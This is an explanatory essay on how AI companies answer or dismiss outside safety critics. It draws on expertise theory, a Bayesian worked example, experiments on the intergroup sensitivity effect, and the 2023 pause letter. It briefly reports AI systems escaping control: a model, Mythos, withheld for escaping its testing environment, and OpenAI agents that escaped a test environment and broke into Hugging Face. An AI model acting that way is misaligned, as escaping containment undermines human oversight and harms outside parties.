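# How AI companies treat outside safety critics as uninformed

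## When it is reasonable to discount an outside critic

Many of the people who say advanced AI systems are unsafe have never worked at a company that trains them. Unlike the staff, they cannot see the unreleased models, test results and internal plans on which a judgement about safety may depend. Staff sometimes use this information to answer critics in detail. At other times they dismiss the criticism, saying the critic does not know enough to deserve an answer. Engineers and officials in older industries, including aviation and nuclear power, have done the same, and in some cases they were right about the critic. It is hard to tell, before anyone knows the outcome, whether "they don't understand our work" is a good reason to give a warning less weight or an excuse to ignore it.

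In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, one of the companies that train the most capable general AI models, and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, replied on X that asking Coxon about extinction "is like asking your AC guy about climate change", according to Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'*. The joke is about Coxon's expertise and has no bearing on whether his warning is true. Even as a comment on his expertise, it is only half fair. By his own account, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Unlike an air-conditioning installer, who doesn't make the climate, Coxon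 helped make the thing he was warning about. Still, knowing how to train today's model is different from knowing what a much stronger one would do to the world, and Delangue may have had that difference in mind.

An *insider* is an employee of the criticised organisation who has access to its systems and data. An *outside critic* is someone with neither that employment nor that access who says the work is unsafe. Coxon, a former employee who once had access, is a borderline case. Delangue also fits awkwardly, since he ran neither of the companies under criticism.

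*Dismissal* means rejecting a criticism because of who makes it, without answering what it says. *Discounting* means giving a criticism less weight because one judges its source less reliable, which may be reasonable. A former OpenAI employee who had known Coxon there objected instead to the substance of the warning. He told the BBC that the new fear of extinction seemed exaggerated because it came with too little detail and evidence, as Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të* relayed in Albanian. Whether or not that objection is right, Coxon could answer it by supplying the detail, but he can't change being the AC guy.

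### Four complaints in one word

When insiders call a critic uninformed, they may mean that the critic lacks facts, lacks technical skill, misjudges what is feasible, or belongs to the wrong field. Evidence for one of these complaints does little to support the others.

A critic who lacks facts might say that a company never tested a model for some danger when it did. The company can quickly end that dispute by publishing the test. But publishing more reports will not help a critic who lacks technical skill, who may misread them.

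Some critics are faulted for proposing impractical remedies, ones that nobody can build or that cost far more than the critic supposes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to making this complaint in an interview with Politico that ynet's *דברים רעים יקרו, צריך להשלים עם זה* reported in Hebrew. He rejected the demand that development wait until developers can prevent every cyberattack, fraud or misuse, describing it as an unacceptable bargain. Altman did not call anyone uninformed, and the word would have been a poor fit because the disagreement is only partly technical. He knows more than most people about how long such a wait would last, which is an engineering question, but running an AI company gives him no special knowledge of how much harm the public should accept in the meantime, which is a question about values.

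Delangue's remark is a version of the complaint that a critic works in the wrong field. That complaint can be serious, but it needs an argument about which field is the right one, and for a question such as human extinction no profession is the obvious choice.

The complaint about facts stems from *information asymmetry*, meaning that insiders have information critics cannot see, such as test results or details of unreleased models. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was withholding a model called Mythos because the model could escape its testing environment on its own, Business Today reported. Most outsiders had to take the company's description on trust. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their wording in the press and express fear in private, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026), and an outside critic cannot check that either.

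It can be reasonable to discount critics who lack information that insiders have, but the insiders' own organisation keeps that information from them, sometimes for good reasons such as security. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 and accused them of, among other things, passing sensitive information to an outside review group without following the proper procedure, as Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reported. The company denied that it had punished them for raising concerns, and the researchers argued that safety work requires free collaboration with outside experts, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Whoever was right, an organisation that controls what outsiders may see has weak grounds for dismissing them as uninformed unless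 it explains what the missing facts would change.

*Expertise asymmetry* means that one side has skills the other lacks, and it can favor either side. The engineer knows how to train a model, but a critic who has spent twenty years on bank fraud or epidemics may know much more about the harm the model could do.

### Competence without a job in the field

*The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) describes three levels of expertise, which bear on how much someone must be able to do before their opinion on a technical matter counts. The levels are based on the experience of sociologists who live among scientists to study them. These sociologists start with no expertise. With time, some reach *interactional expertise*, which is enough to hold an interesting conversation with the scientists and analyse what they do. *Contributory expertise* is enough to add to the science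 itself. Collins himself is an example of the middle level. According to a review in American Scientist, he studied physicists hunting for gravitational waves until he could discuss the subject in a way that passes for expertise, though he could neither run the experiments nor work through the mathematics.

Collins and Evans's main case involves critics without credentials, the sheep farmers of Cumbria in northern England. After fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident contaminated the Cumbrian hills, government scientists had to decide how the farmers should handle their sheep. The farmers knew how sheep graze on those hills and how rainwater moves across them, and they had farmed for decades beside the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant. Drawing on fieldwork by the sociologist Brian Wynne, Collins and Evans judged that the farmers had contributory expertise that in some respects exceeded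 that of the ministry scientists, who were reluctant to take any advice from them.

Collins and Evans wanted the farmers' knowledge combined with the scientists', not substituted for it, and that requires only one side to learn to talk to the other. The farmers did not need to become fluent in radiation ecology if the scientists learned enough about sheep to understand them. Failing that, a go-between who understood both sides could have spoken for the farmers. The same reasoning puts much of the burden on insiders at a technology company. A critic's clumsy vocabulary is a poor reason to discount the criticism if someone at the company could translate it.

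Collins and Evans insisted that experience-based experts are small specialist groups. They also held that scientists have nothing special to offer on public technical decisions outside their own specialism. This applies to an insider who trains language models and makes claims about labour markets or nuclear deterrence. Critics thought the theory's middle category, interactional expertise, was too generous. Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, objected that Collins had put activists, critics, journalists and sociologists on the same epistemological level. *Expertise revisited II*, a later paper from the same research programme, concedes that interactional expertise is only rarely relevant when citizens intervene in technical decisions, and that merely invoking the concept does not make an intervention legitimate. So speaking fluently about AI is at most a reason to give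 a critic a hearing. The sheep farmers had a stronger claim because they had knowledge the scientists needed and lacked.

### Judging a source one cannot check

A minister or journalist who hears an insider and a critic contradict each other usually cannot settle the technical point. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked whether such a novice can still have good grounds for believing one side. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each side offers, how many other experts agree with each side, what third parties think of each side's competence (credentials included), each side's interests and biases, and each side's track record.

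Goldman thought that a listener who cannot fully follow a debate may still reasonably suspect that one speaker knows more if that speaker has a rebuttal for every point and the other never rebuts anything. He warned, though, that a practised debater can give this impression without knowing more. An insider who dismisses a critic without answering the critic's arguments gives the listener no such evidence.

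On interests, Goldman cited a 1999 comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports with non-profit sponsors, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. The figures show how much the conclusions of two qualified groups can differ when one has money at stake, but they do not prove that the company-sponsored reports were wrong, since companies may choose to fund studies of their better drugs. AI company staff often hold shares in their employer. Critics also have interests, such as reputation and funding, and Goldman acknowledged that both sides are often compromised.

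Alvin Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence for judging experts. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether the astronomer was right. By checking enough such predictions, a novice can verify expertise he does not share. This method works well for aircraft faults but not at all for human extinction, because nobody would be left to check the prediction. Both the worried and the unworried are therefore asking for trust without a record on the main question. They can build a record on smaller questions, such as whether models would learn to break out of test environments.

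Unlike Goldman's novice, insiders have their own opinions on the subject. Experts commonly rate other experts by comparing the other person's views with their own, which Goldman calls *direct calibration*, a term he took from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. This saves time and often works, but a critic who disagrees gets a low rating for disagreeing, and the low rating then becomes the reason not to reconsider. Insiders have a further reason to suspect their ratings. Experiments on the intergroup sensitivity effect found that people receive the same criticism of their group worse from an outsider than from a member. Mizrahi goes much further in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, contending that expert judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' and that experts are prone to much the same biases. That seems too strong as a general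 rule, since engineers often succeed in landing spacecraft. It is more convincing where feedback is slow or absent, as it is for most forecasts about future AI.

### When a warning is probably wrong and still worth acting on

Suppose an insider thinks there is a 1% chance that a product has a serious flaw. Outside critics raise an alarm in 60% of cases where there is a flaw and in 20% of cases where there is none. They now raise one. The chance of a flaw becomes

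(0.60 × 0.01) / (0.60 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.99) = 0.006 / 0.204 ≈ 2.9%.

Of 10,000 such products, 100 have the flaw, and critics raise the alarm about 60 of them. They also raise it about 1,980 of the 9,900 products without the flaw. Only 60 of the 2,040 alarms are correct, or one in 34, so an insider who says "these people are nearly always wrong" is telling the truth.

If a check is certain to find any flaw, and missing a flaw costs 50 times as much as a check, then checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flaw is above 1 in 50, or 2%. The insider should therefore check at 2.9% but not at 1%. Checking all 2,040 alarms costs 2,040 units and averts 60 losses of 50 units each, or 3,000 units in all. Ignoring the critics is therefore more expensive than checking every alarm, even though they are wrong 33 times in 34.

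Discounting the critics can still be honest in this example. If they were a little worse, raising the alarm in 30% of sound cases instead of 20%, the chance of a real problem after an alarm would be just under 2%, and the check would no longer be worthwhile. Private information can also justify discounting. An insider with good unpublished test results might start with a 0.5% chance of a problem, which the alarm would raise only to about 1.5%. Insiders still need to do this calculation before dismissing an alarm, because one that is probably wrong may still be worth checking.

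The case for discounting critics is strongest when they raise the alarm equally often whether or not there is a flaw. If they do so 60% of the time in both cases, the chance of a flaw stays at 1% after the alarm. Such an alarm carries no information, even if the critics are sincere. Goldman proved a parallel result about agreement among experts. If a second expert is just as likely to echo the first when the claim is false as when it is true, the second opinion adds nothing, whether he echoes it always or only 40% of the time. In the original example, one alarm raises the chance of a flaw from 1% to 2.9%. A second alarm from a critic who reached it independently, with the same error rates, would raise it to about 8%, but one from a critic who merely repeated the first would leave it at 2.9%. Likewise, a hundred employees who took their confidence from the chief executive count as one opinion.

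Some AI critics may well be uninformative in this way, objecting to every release whatever its properties. But to show this, an insider needs to know how often the critic objects to unsafe releases as well as to safe ones, and a long list of false alarms supplies only the second frequency. The calculation also leaves out the critic's reasons. Critics usually give them, and a claim that a particular safeguard fails under a particular condition can be checked even when it comes from someone who complains about everything. Insiders cannot answer every letter, so it is fair to read a critic with a poor record last, but the record does not refute the critic's claim.

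### Five questions for any case

Anyone can put the same questions to a dispute between insiders and critics, whatever the industry.

1. What did the critics say? A specific claim about a mechanism deserves a different reply from a general expression of dread.
2. What did the insiders know at the time? Facts that surfaced later do not count against them, and facts they held back do.
3. What did they reply, in their own words, if they replied at all?
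4. Did the reply meet the argument? A reply can be rude and still meet it, and a courteous one can miss it altogether.
5. What happened? This matters less than it seems to. Of the 2,040 alarms in the example, 1,980 end with a sound product and an insider who feels vindicated, and in every one of them checking was the right decision.

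## What experiments show about rejecting criticism from outsiders

To judge how seriously to take a warning, an insider needs to know the critic's track record and reasons. The intergroup sensitivity effect suggests that people also consider whether the critic belongs to their own group. In experiments on this effect, an outsider is usually just someone from another country, university or firm.

### The same words from a member and an outsider

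Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002), in *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*, gave Australians a script in which someone made either positive or negative comments about Australia. Some readers learned that the speaker was Australian, others that the speaker was foreign. Readers took criticism from a fellow Australian surprisingly well but reacted defensively to the same criticism from a foreigner. The pattern held when the group was university students instead of a nation. Readers were equally open to praise from either source, as Adelman and Verkuyten (2020) note in *Rules of engagement*, so they were not simply hostile to outsiders.

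In an experiment described in the University of Queensland's *It's ok if we say it, but no-one else can* (2004), a critic called Australians intolerant of Asians, racist towards Aborigines and uncultured. When readers thought the critic was Australian, 5% strongly disagreed, compared with half when they thought the critic was English. Readers may have assumed that a foreigner knew less about Australia. Hornsey and Imani (2004), in *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, tested this by varying how much experience of Australia the foreign critic had. Foreigners who had lived and worked there for several years met just as much defensiveness as those who had never visited.

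Hornsey and Imani also asked readers how constructive they thought the critic's intentions were and how experienced the critic seemed. Perceived intentions accounted statistically for the gap in reactions to Australian and foreign critics, but perceived experience did not. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of critics because the experimenters only measured these perceptions. Someone who already dislikes a critic may then suspect the critic's motives.

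If the result carries over to companies, insiders who call a critic uninformed may often be objecting to something else, and more credentials would not help the critic much. The result may not carry over fully, because judging whether Australians are uncultured takes no special knowledge, whereas experience clearly matters when judging whether a safeguard on an AI model will hold. Insiders can also reasonably consider a critic's motives, since Goldman includes interests in his list of evidence for a novice. But a suspect motive, such as those OpenAI has suggested by bringing up its critics' funding, is a reason to check a claim and does not show that the claim is false.

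Better arguments do not seem to help outside critics either. Esposo, Hornsey and Spoor (2013), in *Shooting the messenger*, compared four models of how argument quality might change the effect, and concluded that people reject outside critics of their group whether the argument is good or bad.

### A critic from the company next door

The experiment closest to a technology company used an imaginary takeover. In *The intergroup sensitivity effect in mergers and acquisitions*, Liang, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) recruited 517 people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and kept the 452 who passed a comprehension check. Participants imagined having worked for five years at Sun Group, a large retailer that had just bought a smaller firm called Moon Group. A colleague named Alex then complained to them about the workplace culture, the leadership and the physical environment. Alex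 came from Sun Group in half the conditions and from Moon Group in the rest.

Participants judged the criticism more negatively when Alex came from Moon Group, with a *d* of 0.71. Psychologists calculate *d* by dividing the difference between two groups' average ratings by the typical spread of ratings within a group. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person who heard the Moon Group version would judge the criticism more harshly than a random person who heard the Sun Group version about 69% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The difference in how much participants liked Alex was smaller, with a *d* of 0.47. Liang and colleagues had fewer than the 504 participants they had calculated they needed, but they had planned for an effect of only 0.25, so the shortfall matters little.

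Liang and colleagues asked whether Alex's comments were well-informed, whether Alex had the right to comment, and whether Alex was qualified to. The average across the three questions fell from 3.66 out of 5 for the Sun Group colleague to 2.90 for the one from Moon Group. This looks like insiders calling an outsider ignorant for saying what a colleague could have said, but the lower rating could also be reasonable, because a person who has just arrived from another firm probably does know less about the culture at Sun Group. The experiment did not vary how long Alex had been there, whereas Hornsey and Imani had varied length of stay for the foreigners in theirs.

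The effect appeared again in a second experiment, with 587 people, whether the stated purpose of the takeover was growth or learning from the other firm. Liang and colleagues disclose that they left out an earlier experiment because many participants failed the comprehension check and the small remaining sample showed no significant effects.

The paper mentions engineers only in an illustrative remark that they might resent design suggestions from the marketing department. None of the studies on the intergroup sensitivity effect, advice-taking or lawsuits recruited AI workers or set out to test technical staff. The participants were mostly students, members of online panels and people doing small paid tasks. The studies can therefore show that a tendency exists in ordinary people, but they don't measure how strong it is at OpenAI or Anthropic. It could be weaker there, because an engineer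 can test a technical claim instead of judging the person who made it, or may regard an outside engineer as a member of the same profession. It could also be stronger, because many AI staff believe in their company's mission and own part of the company.

### What people do to the critic

People can call a comment offensive without giving anything up. In *Motivated Collective Defensiveness*, Thürmer, McCrea and McIntyre (2019) measured what people would give up to answer one. They told 118 students at the University of Wyoming that someone had criticised Wyoming students for lacking culture and diversity. The supposed author was either another Wyoming student or a student at a rival university in Colorado. Participants had five minutes in total to spend writing a response or solving anagrams.

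Students spent an average of 129 seconds answering the outsider and 90 seconds answering the fellow student, and those who answered the outsider solved fewer anagrams (3.7 against 5.2). Spending longer on an answer is, if anything, the opposite of dismissing the comment. The content of the answers is more informative than the time spent on them. Students disagreed with the comment about equally whoever wrote it, but 21% attacked the author when it came from an outsider, compared with 3% when it came from a fellow student.

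The experimenters then showed 153 students at the University of Konstanz in Germany a comment calling Europeans old-fashioned and arrogant. Of those who thought it came from the United States, 59% attacked the author, compared with 29% of those who thought it came from Europe. One student dismissed the author as uninformed, writing that the comment sounded like "an American who has absolutely no clue what she is talking about". All the students read the same comment, so its content could not have shown that an American author knew less than a European one.

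When a third group of students could win a gift card by solving anagrams, the time they spent answering criticism no longer differed reliably between insiders and outsiders. They still attacked the outsider more often than the insider (26% against 13%). Thürmer and colleagues also found that the urge to argue with outsiders disappeared once students had praised their group for some other virtue, which suggests they were protecting the group's image.

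People also punish critics more when they are outsiders. In five experiments with 787 participants, *Beyond motivated reasoning* (Thürmer and McCrea, 2018) found that people gave up money to punish critics, excluded them from a pool of research participants and turned down their offers in a bargaining game more when the critics were outsiders than when they were members who had made the same criticism. *Data from Message Source Effects on Rejection and Costly Punishment of Criticism* (Thürmer and McCrea, 2025) puts the effect on behaviour at a *d* of about 0.27, well below the 0.63 to 1.0 found for opinions given in questionnaires in earlier work. At 0.27, a random person responding to an outsider would be harsher than a random person responding to a member about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. An atlas of replications lists one successful replication of *Beyond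 motivated reasoning*, by the same two researchers.

### Loyalty or manners

Sutton, Elder and Douglas (2006), in *Reactions to internal and external criticism of outgroups*, showed British participants criticisms of Australians. The British participants also responded more favourably when the critic was Australian. If people resisted outside criticism only because their group's reputation is part of their own, the critic's nationality should not have mattered to them. As in the Australian studies, their reaction depended on the critic's apparent motives and not on the critic's experience. Sutton and colleagues concluded that people were applying a social convention that it is bad manners to criticise a group you do not belong to.

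Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, tried to separate the two explanations. They described the classic studies as "largely underpowered", meaning their samples were too small to detect the effects reliably, and objected that the studies relied on questionnaires with nothing at stake. Published effects from small samples also tend to be exaggerated, which is a reason for caution about the early Australian figures. Thürmer and McCrea preregistered a prediction that only people who identified strongly with a criticised group would pay to punish its critics, but the prediction failed. Members of the criticised group showed the effect, but it was even larger in bystanders, both in what they said and in what they did.

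McCrea, Erion and Thürmer (2021), in *Why punish critical outgroup commenters*, got the same result in a second registered experiment. Their participants punished critics who would never learn of the punishment, so they can't have been trying to improve the critics' behavior. Their motive looks more like retribution. *Outgroup criticism motivates hostile retribution* (Thürmer and McCrea, 2022) reports that the two registered experiments had 1,459 and 828 participants, so the basic effect is unlikely to be an accident of small samples.

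The largest of these experiments suggests that manners differ between countries. In 2023, Thürmer and McCrea showed four critical comments to each of 2,207 people in Canada, China and Japan. After each one, participants decided how many lottery tickets the commenter should get, from none to twelve, and received half that number themselves, so that withholding tickets cost them something. People in all three countries were harder on outside critics of their own nation. Canadians and Japanese also objected when outsiders criticised someone else's nation, but the Chinese participants did not. A rule of manners that everybody shared would have shown up in all three. (A programming error made most of the Chinese lottery screens display the wrong unit, though the questionnaire answers, which it did not touch, pointed the same way.)

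That experiment is a poor model of a safety dispute because its participants read insults, with no evidence that they could check. One comment called the people of a country dim-witted, and another said that they could not be trusted and would cheat at every opportunity. Identical wording does not really mean the same thing from both speakers, since a member who calls the group dim-witted is being rueful and an outsider who does so is being abusive. This objection applies much less to the study by Liang and colleagues, in which Alex made ordinary complaints about an office.

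The convention against outsiders criticising a group may also be weaker for companies than for nations. Few people think it rude for a customer to criticise a car maker, and it would be odd if the convention protected AI firms more. Still, the loyalty and manners explanations make much the same prediction about a company's staff, that they will respond coolly to outside critics.

### Advice, power and feeling expert

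Insiders might underrate outside critics without any feeling about groups, simply because people underrate other people's opinions. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice taking in decision making*, asked participants for the dates of historical events, showed them another person's estimate and let them revise their own. The measure of how far someone moves is

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

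Suppose you guess that a canal opened in 1850, an adviser says 1890 and you settle on 1862. You have moved 12 of the 40 years toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.3, which is fairly typical for studies of this kind. Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants likewise stayed closer to their own first answer than to the advice. The researchers' explanations included that people can see the reasons for their own opinion but not for someone else's. They also found that an adviser could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one, so a critic whose first alarm turns out to be false may struggle to regain trust.

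Underweighting advice adds little error when you and the adviser are equally accurate, but much more when the adviser has the relevant expertise, as the Cumbrian farmers did about sheep. Suppose your errors and the adviser's are independent and unbiased, and each of you has an average squared error of 100. If you ignore the advice, your error stays at 100. Giving the advice a weight of 0.3 reduces it to 0.49 × 100 + 0.09 × 100 = 58, close to the 50 you would get by weighting both estimates equally. If the adviser's squared error is instead 25, a weight of 0.3 gives about 51, while the best possible weight, 0.8, gives 20.

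Power seems to make people less willing to take advice. In *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, See, Morrison and colleagues (2011) asked working professionals to rate their own power and asked their co-workers to rate how well they took advice. Those who rated themselves as more powerful were rated as taking less advice. In two later experiments, the researchers manipulated people's sense of power. Those who felt powerful again gave advice less weight, apparently because they were more confident in their own judgement, and in the last experiment their final answers were also less accurate. The survey has the advantage of covering real workplaces, but it can't show that power caused people to take less advice, because confident people who ignore advice may also be more likely to get promoted.

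The evidence that feeling expert makes people closed-minded is weaker. Ottati, Price and colleagues (2015), in *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition*, argued that society allows experts to be dogmatic, so people who are led to feel expert become less open to other views. When Calin-Jageman (2018) repeated the work in *Direct replications of Ottati et al. (2015)*, the effect occurred with some ways of making people feel expert and not with others. Even if the effect were robust, it would be hard to apply to an engineer with real expertise, who may be right to pay less attention to other views than a participant whom an experimenter has flattered into feeling expert.

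### One lawsuit, two readings

Babcock and Loewenstein's *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) describes experiments that they and their colleagues based on a Texas lawsuit. A motorcyclist had collided with a car and sued its driver for $100,000. The experimenters randomly assigned students to play the plaintiff or the defendant and gave both sides the same 27 pages of testimony, police reports and maps. Each student privately guessed how much a judge had awarded, with a cash bonus for coming within $5,000. Students also wrote down what they thought a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement. The pairs then had 30 minutes to agree on a sum. Both sides lost money for every five minutes that passed, and if they failed to agree, the judge's award applied.

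On average, plaintiffs guessed that the judge had awarded about $14,500 more than defendants guessed. Plaintiffs also put the fair settlement about $17,700 higher. Pairs whose guesses were far apart were less likely to settle. The students had no private information, since both sides read the same file. They had no ideological history with the question, since they had been randomly assigned their sides a few minutes earlier. They also had no reason to posture, because their guesses were secret and honest guesses earned them more money.

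The next experiment changed only when students learned their side. Some learned it before reading the file and others afterwards. The gap between the two sides' guesses was about $18,600 in the first group and about $6,900 in the second, and 28% of negotiations failed in the first group compared with 6% in the second. All the students had the same stake in the outcome by the time they guessed, but only the first group had read the file as advocates. Most of the bias must therefore have entered during the reading, probably by affecting which facts struck them as important.

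Telling students about the bias did not remove it. They expected it to affect their opponents but not themselves. When students read about the bias and then listed the weaknesses of their own case, the gap fell from about $21,800 to about $4,700, and the rate of failed negotiations fell from 35% to 4%.

Babcock and Loewenstein also describe a survey of people doing their real jobs, rather than students playing for a few dollars. They and a colleague asked the presidents of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which nearby districts were comparable to their own, a comparison that matters in pay negotiations. The districts the union presidents listed paid an average salary of about $27,600, compared with about $26,900 for those the board presidents listed.

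A safety researcher at an AI company is in a similar position to the students who knew their side before they read the file. The researcher has usually taken the job, and often the shares, before seeing the test results, so a sincere belief that the results are reassuring is weaker evidence than it seems to the researcher. The same holds for a campaigner who reads a company's safety report after years of warning about the company. Both may be sincere, so accusing each other of lying does little good.

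### Ways of wording outside criticism

If much of the resistance comes from suspicion about motives, critics might overcome it by choosing words that signal goodwill. *They Have a Point* (Ireland, Turner and colleagues, 2024) summarises a 2008 study in which Hornsey's group tested three techniques on criticism between nationalities. Opening with praise made people less defensive, but it helped critics from inside the group too, so the gap between insiders and outsiders remained. Admitting a fault in one's own group helped outside critics. Saying that the criticism applied only to some members of the group made no difference. Concrete wording may also help. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people responded better to an outsider who wrote that Italians talk loudly than to one who wrote that Italians are noisy.

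Ireland and colleagues tested praise and self-criticism again, using criticism between racial groups, with 827 students at three American universities. Self-criticism, which had helped outsiders before, did not reduce the effect in any group studied. Praise reduced it among European Americans and Latino Americans. For African Americans, the paper's abstract reports no reduction, but its list of highlights reports one. Advice on how critics should phrase things therefore rests on results that vary by type of group and may not hold for software companies.

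What criticism is about may matter more than how it is presented. Rösler, van Nunspeet and Ellemers (2021), in *Don't tell me about my moral failures but motivate me to improve*, asked employees across many sectors to recall criticism they had received at work about either their competence or their morality. In the first of two studies, which had 196 usable participants, the outside critics were mostly people from other teams or departments of the same organisation. Employees thought better of critics who had questioned their competence rather than their morality, felt more motivated to improve after such criticism, and more often said they had changed their behaviour. This held whether the critic came from inside or outside the group. Recall may exaggerate the difference, since people may find it easier to remember acting on criticism of their competence than on criticism of their morality.

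For a critic of AI companies, this would favour saying "your test misses this failure" over "you are gambling with our lives". But some safety criticism is fundamentally moral. A critic who thinks a company has no right to impose a risk on the public can't turn that into a criticism of its competence without dropping the point. Such a critic might instead explain why they are speaking. *Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism* tested this technique and found the benefits named in its title.

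Outside critics may also change behaviour without winning anyone over. According to Ireland and colleagues, earlier experiments by Rabinovich and Morton found that criticism from outsiders made people more likely to intend to act on environmental problems than criticism from members did. Ireland and colleagues expected the same result, but found that people's willingness to change did not depend on whether the critic was a member or an outsider, even though people liked the outsider less. In *Who says we are bad people* (2010), Rabinovich and Morton thought that outside criticism works best when doing nothing would make the group look bad to others. That gives an outsider a reason to criticise in public. An employee who does so may suffer for it. Hornsey, de Bruijn and colleagues found in *Keeping it in-house* (2005) that people think it less appropriate for members to criticise their group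 in front of outsiders.

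## The 2023 letter calling for a pause, and what AI companies said in 2026

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, though work on existing systems could continue. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, to include all the key companies, and to be imposed by governments if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would then audit.

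By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI methods, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, had signed it. Both had advised Future of Life Institute staff on the text, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Elon Musk signed too, but Fortune (2023) reported that he said in June he had never expected anyone to agree to the pause. Most of the prominent signatories were outsiders, but three were research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, including Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute.

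The signatories took part of their argument from OpenAI. The company had written in February that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to train new models. The signatories replied, "That point is now." Anyone at OpenAI who disagreed could have explained what would have to happen before that point was reached.

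### The replies from inside the industry

Sam Altman responded on 13 April, speaking by video to an event at MIT. He said the letter was missing "most technical nuance about where we need the pause" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He also said that an earlier version had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. He said OpenAI was not doing so and would not for some time, which made the letter "sort of silly" (AIwire, 2023). According to Fox News' *Elon Musk to Tucker Carlson*, he agreed with the call for more caution and rigour but did not think the letter was the best way to pursue them.

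The remark about technical nuance comes closest to calling the critics uninformed, and it was partly fair. Kahn (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100* that the letter did not define a model's power or say how to verify a pause. Two weeks before Altman spoke, the institute's staff had partly answered this by suggesting the total computation in a training run as a rough measure of power. A pause could then apply to runs above some threshold, though they named no figure. Altman, as reported, did not name one either.

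He did point out that the critics had missed the "other things on top of GPT-4" that OpenAI was doing, which raised safety issues of their own. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023), he probably meant plugins, which connect the model to the internet and other software. Pointing this out was more useful than telling critics they lacked technical nuance, because it gave them some idea of where else to look.

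Only OpenAI could authoritatively correct the claim about GPT-5, since nobody outside the company could see what it was training. The mistake was understandable. The Decoder noted that the bank Morgan Stanley had concluded in February, based on Nvidia's chip sales, that training had begun. But the correction had little bearing on whether to slow down, because the published letter does not mention GPT-5 and a pause concerns what companies train next.

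In May Altman told a US Senate hearing that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 in the next six months, the minimum length of the proposed pause. If anything, that made the pause easier for OpenAI to accept. The pause might have been harder on Google, which was developing its Gemini system. It might also have stopped OpenAI from improving GPT-4, depending on what "more powerful" meant. These are reasons to hesitate over a pause, but they do not follow from the correction.

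At the end of May, Altman signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It came from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, and Fortune (2023) remarked that the 22-word statement was hardly more nuanced than the letter. Altman was not contradicting himself, because signing it did not commit him to stopping anything.

An interviewer asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, why he could not simply email his engineers and tell them to pause. Pichai replied that other companies would carry on and that there was no effective way to pause without governments (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*). He thought the spirit of the letter was good. An Anthropic spokesperson told Kahn that the debate was helpful but did not take a position on the pause.

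Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, founder of DeepLearning.AI and Landing AI, argued against the pause at more length in an online event that drew thousands of viewers, as VentureBeat reported. Ng expected AI with general human abilities to take decades, so he thought a six-month delay would do little to make it safer. He also thought a delay would hold up useful applications in education and health care. He doubted that competing companies would stop voluntarily and thought a government-ordered pause would be worse. LeCun wanted governments to regulate products and leave research alone. He compared making human-level AI safe in 2023 to designing seat belts before anyone had built a car. When someone in the audience asked what would justify a pause, he said a company should stop deploying a product if a small trial revealed real harm, but this would not justify a ban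 on research.

LeCun and Ng responded to the proposal itself. Ng came closer to dismissing critics on Twitter, where he objected to governments pausing technologies "they don't understand". But he was calling governments ignorant, and he could hardly have said the same of Bengio or Russell.

The signatories also did not speak for outside critics in general. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors had warned about large language models in 2021 in a paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", which the letter cites. They rejected the letter within days, in a statement on the website of DAIR (2023), a research institute. They supported some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought talk of powerful digital minds was hype that distracted from the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted laws requiring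 companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models. One of the co-authors, Margaret Mitchell, complained that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Altman made a similar complaint, and the fact that Mitchell shared it suggests it was more than an insider's excuse.

### What insiders asked for in 2026

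On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories at launch (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face.

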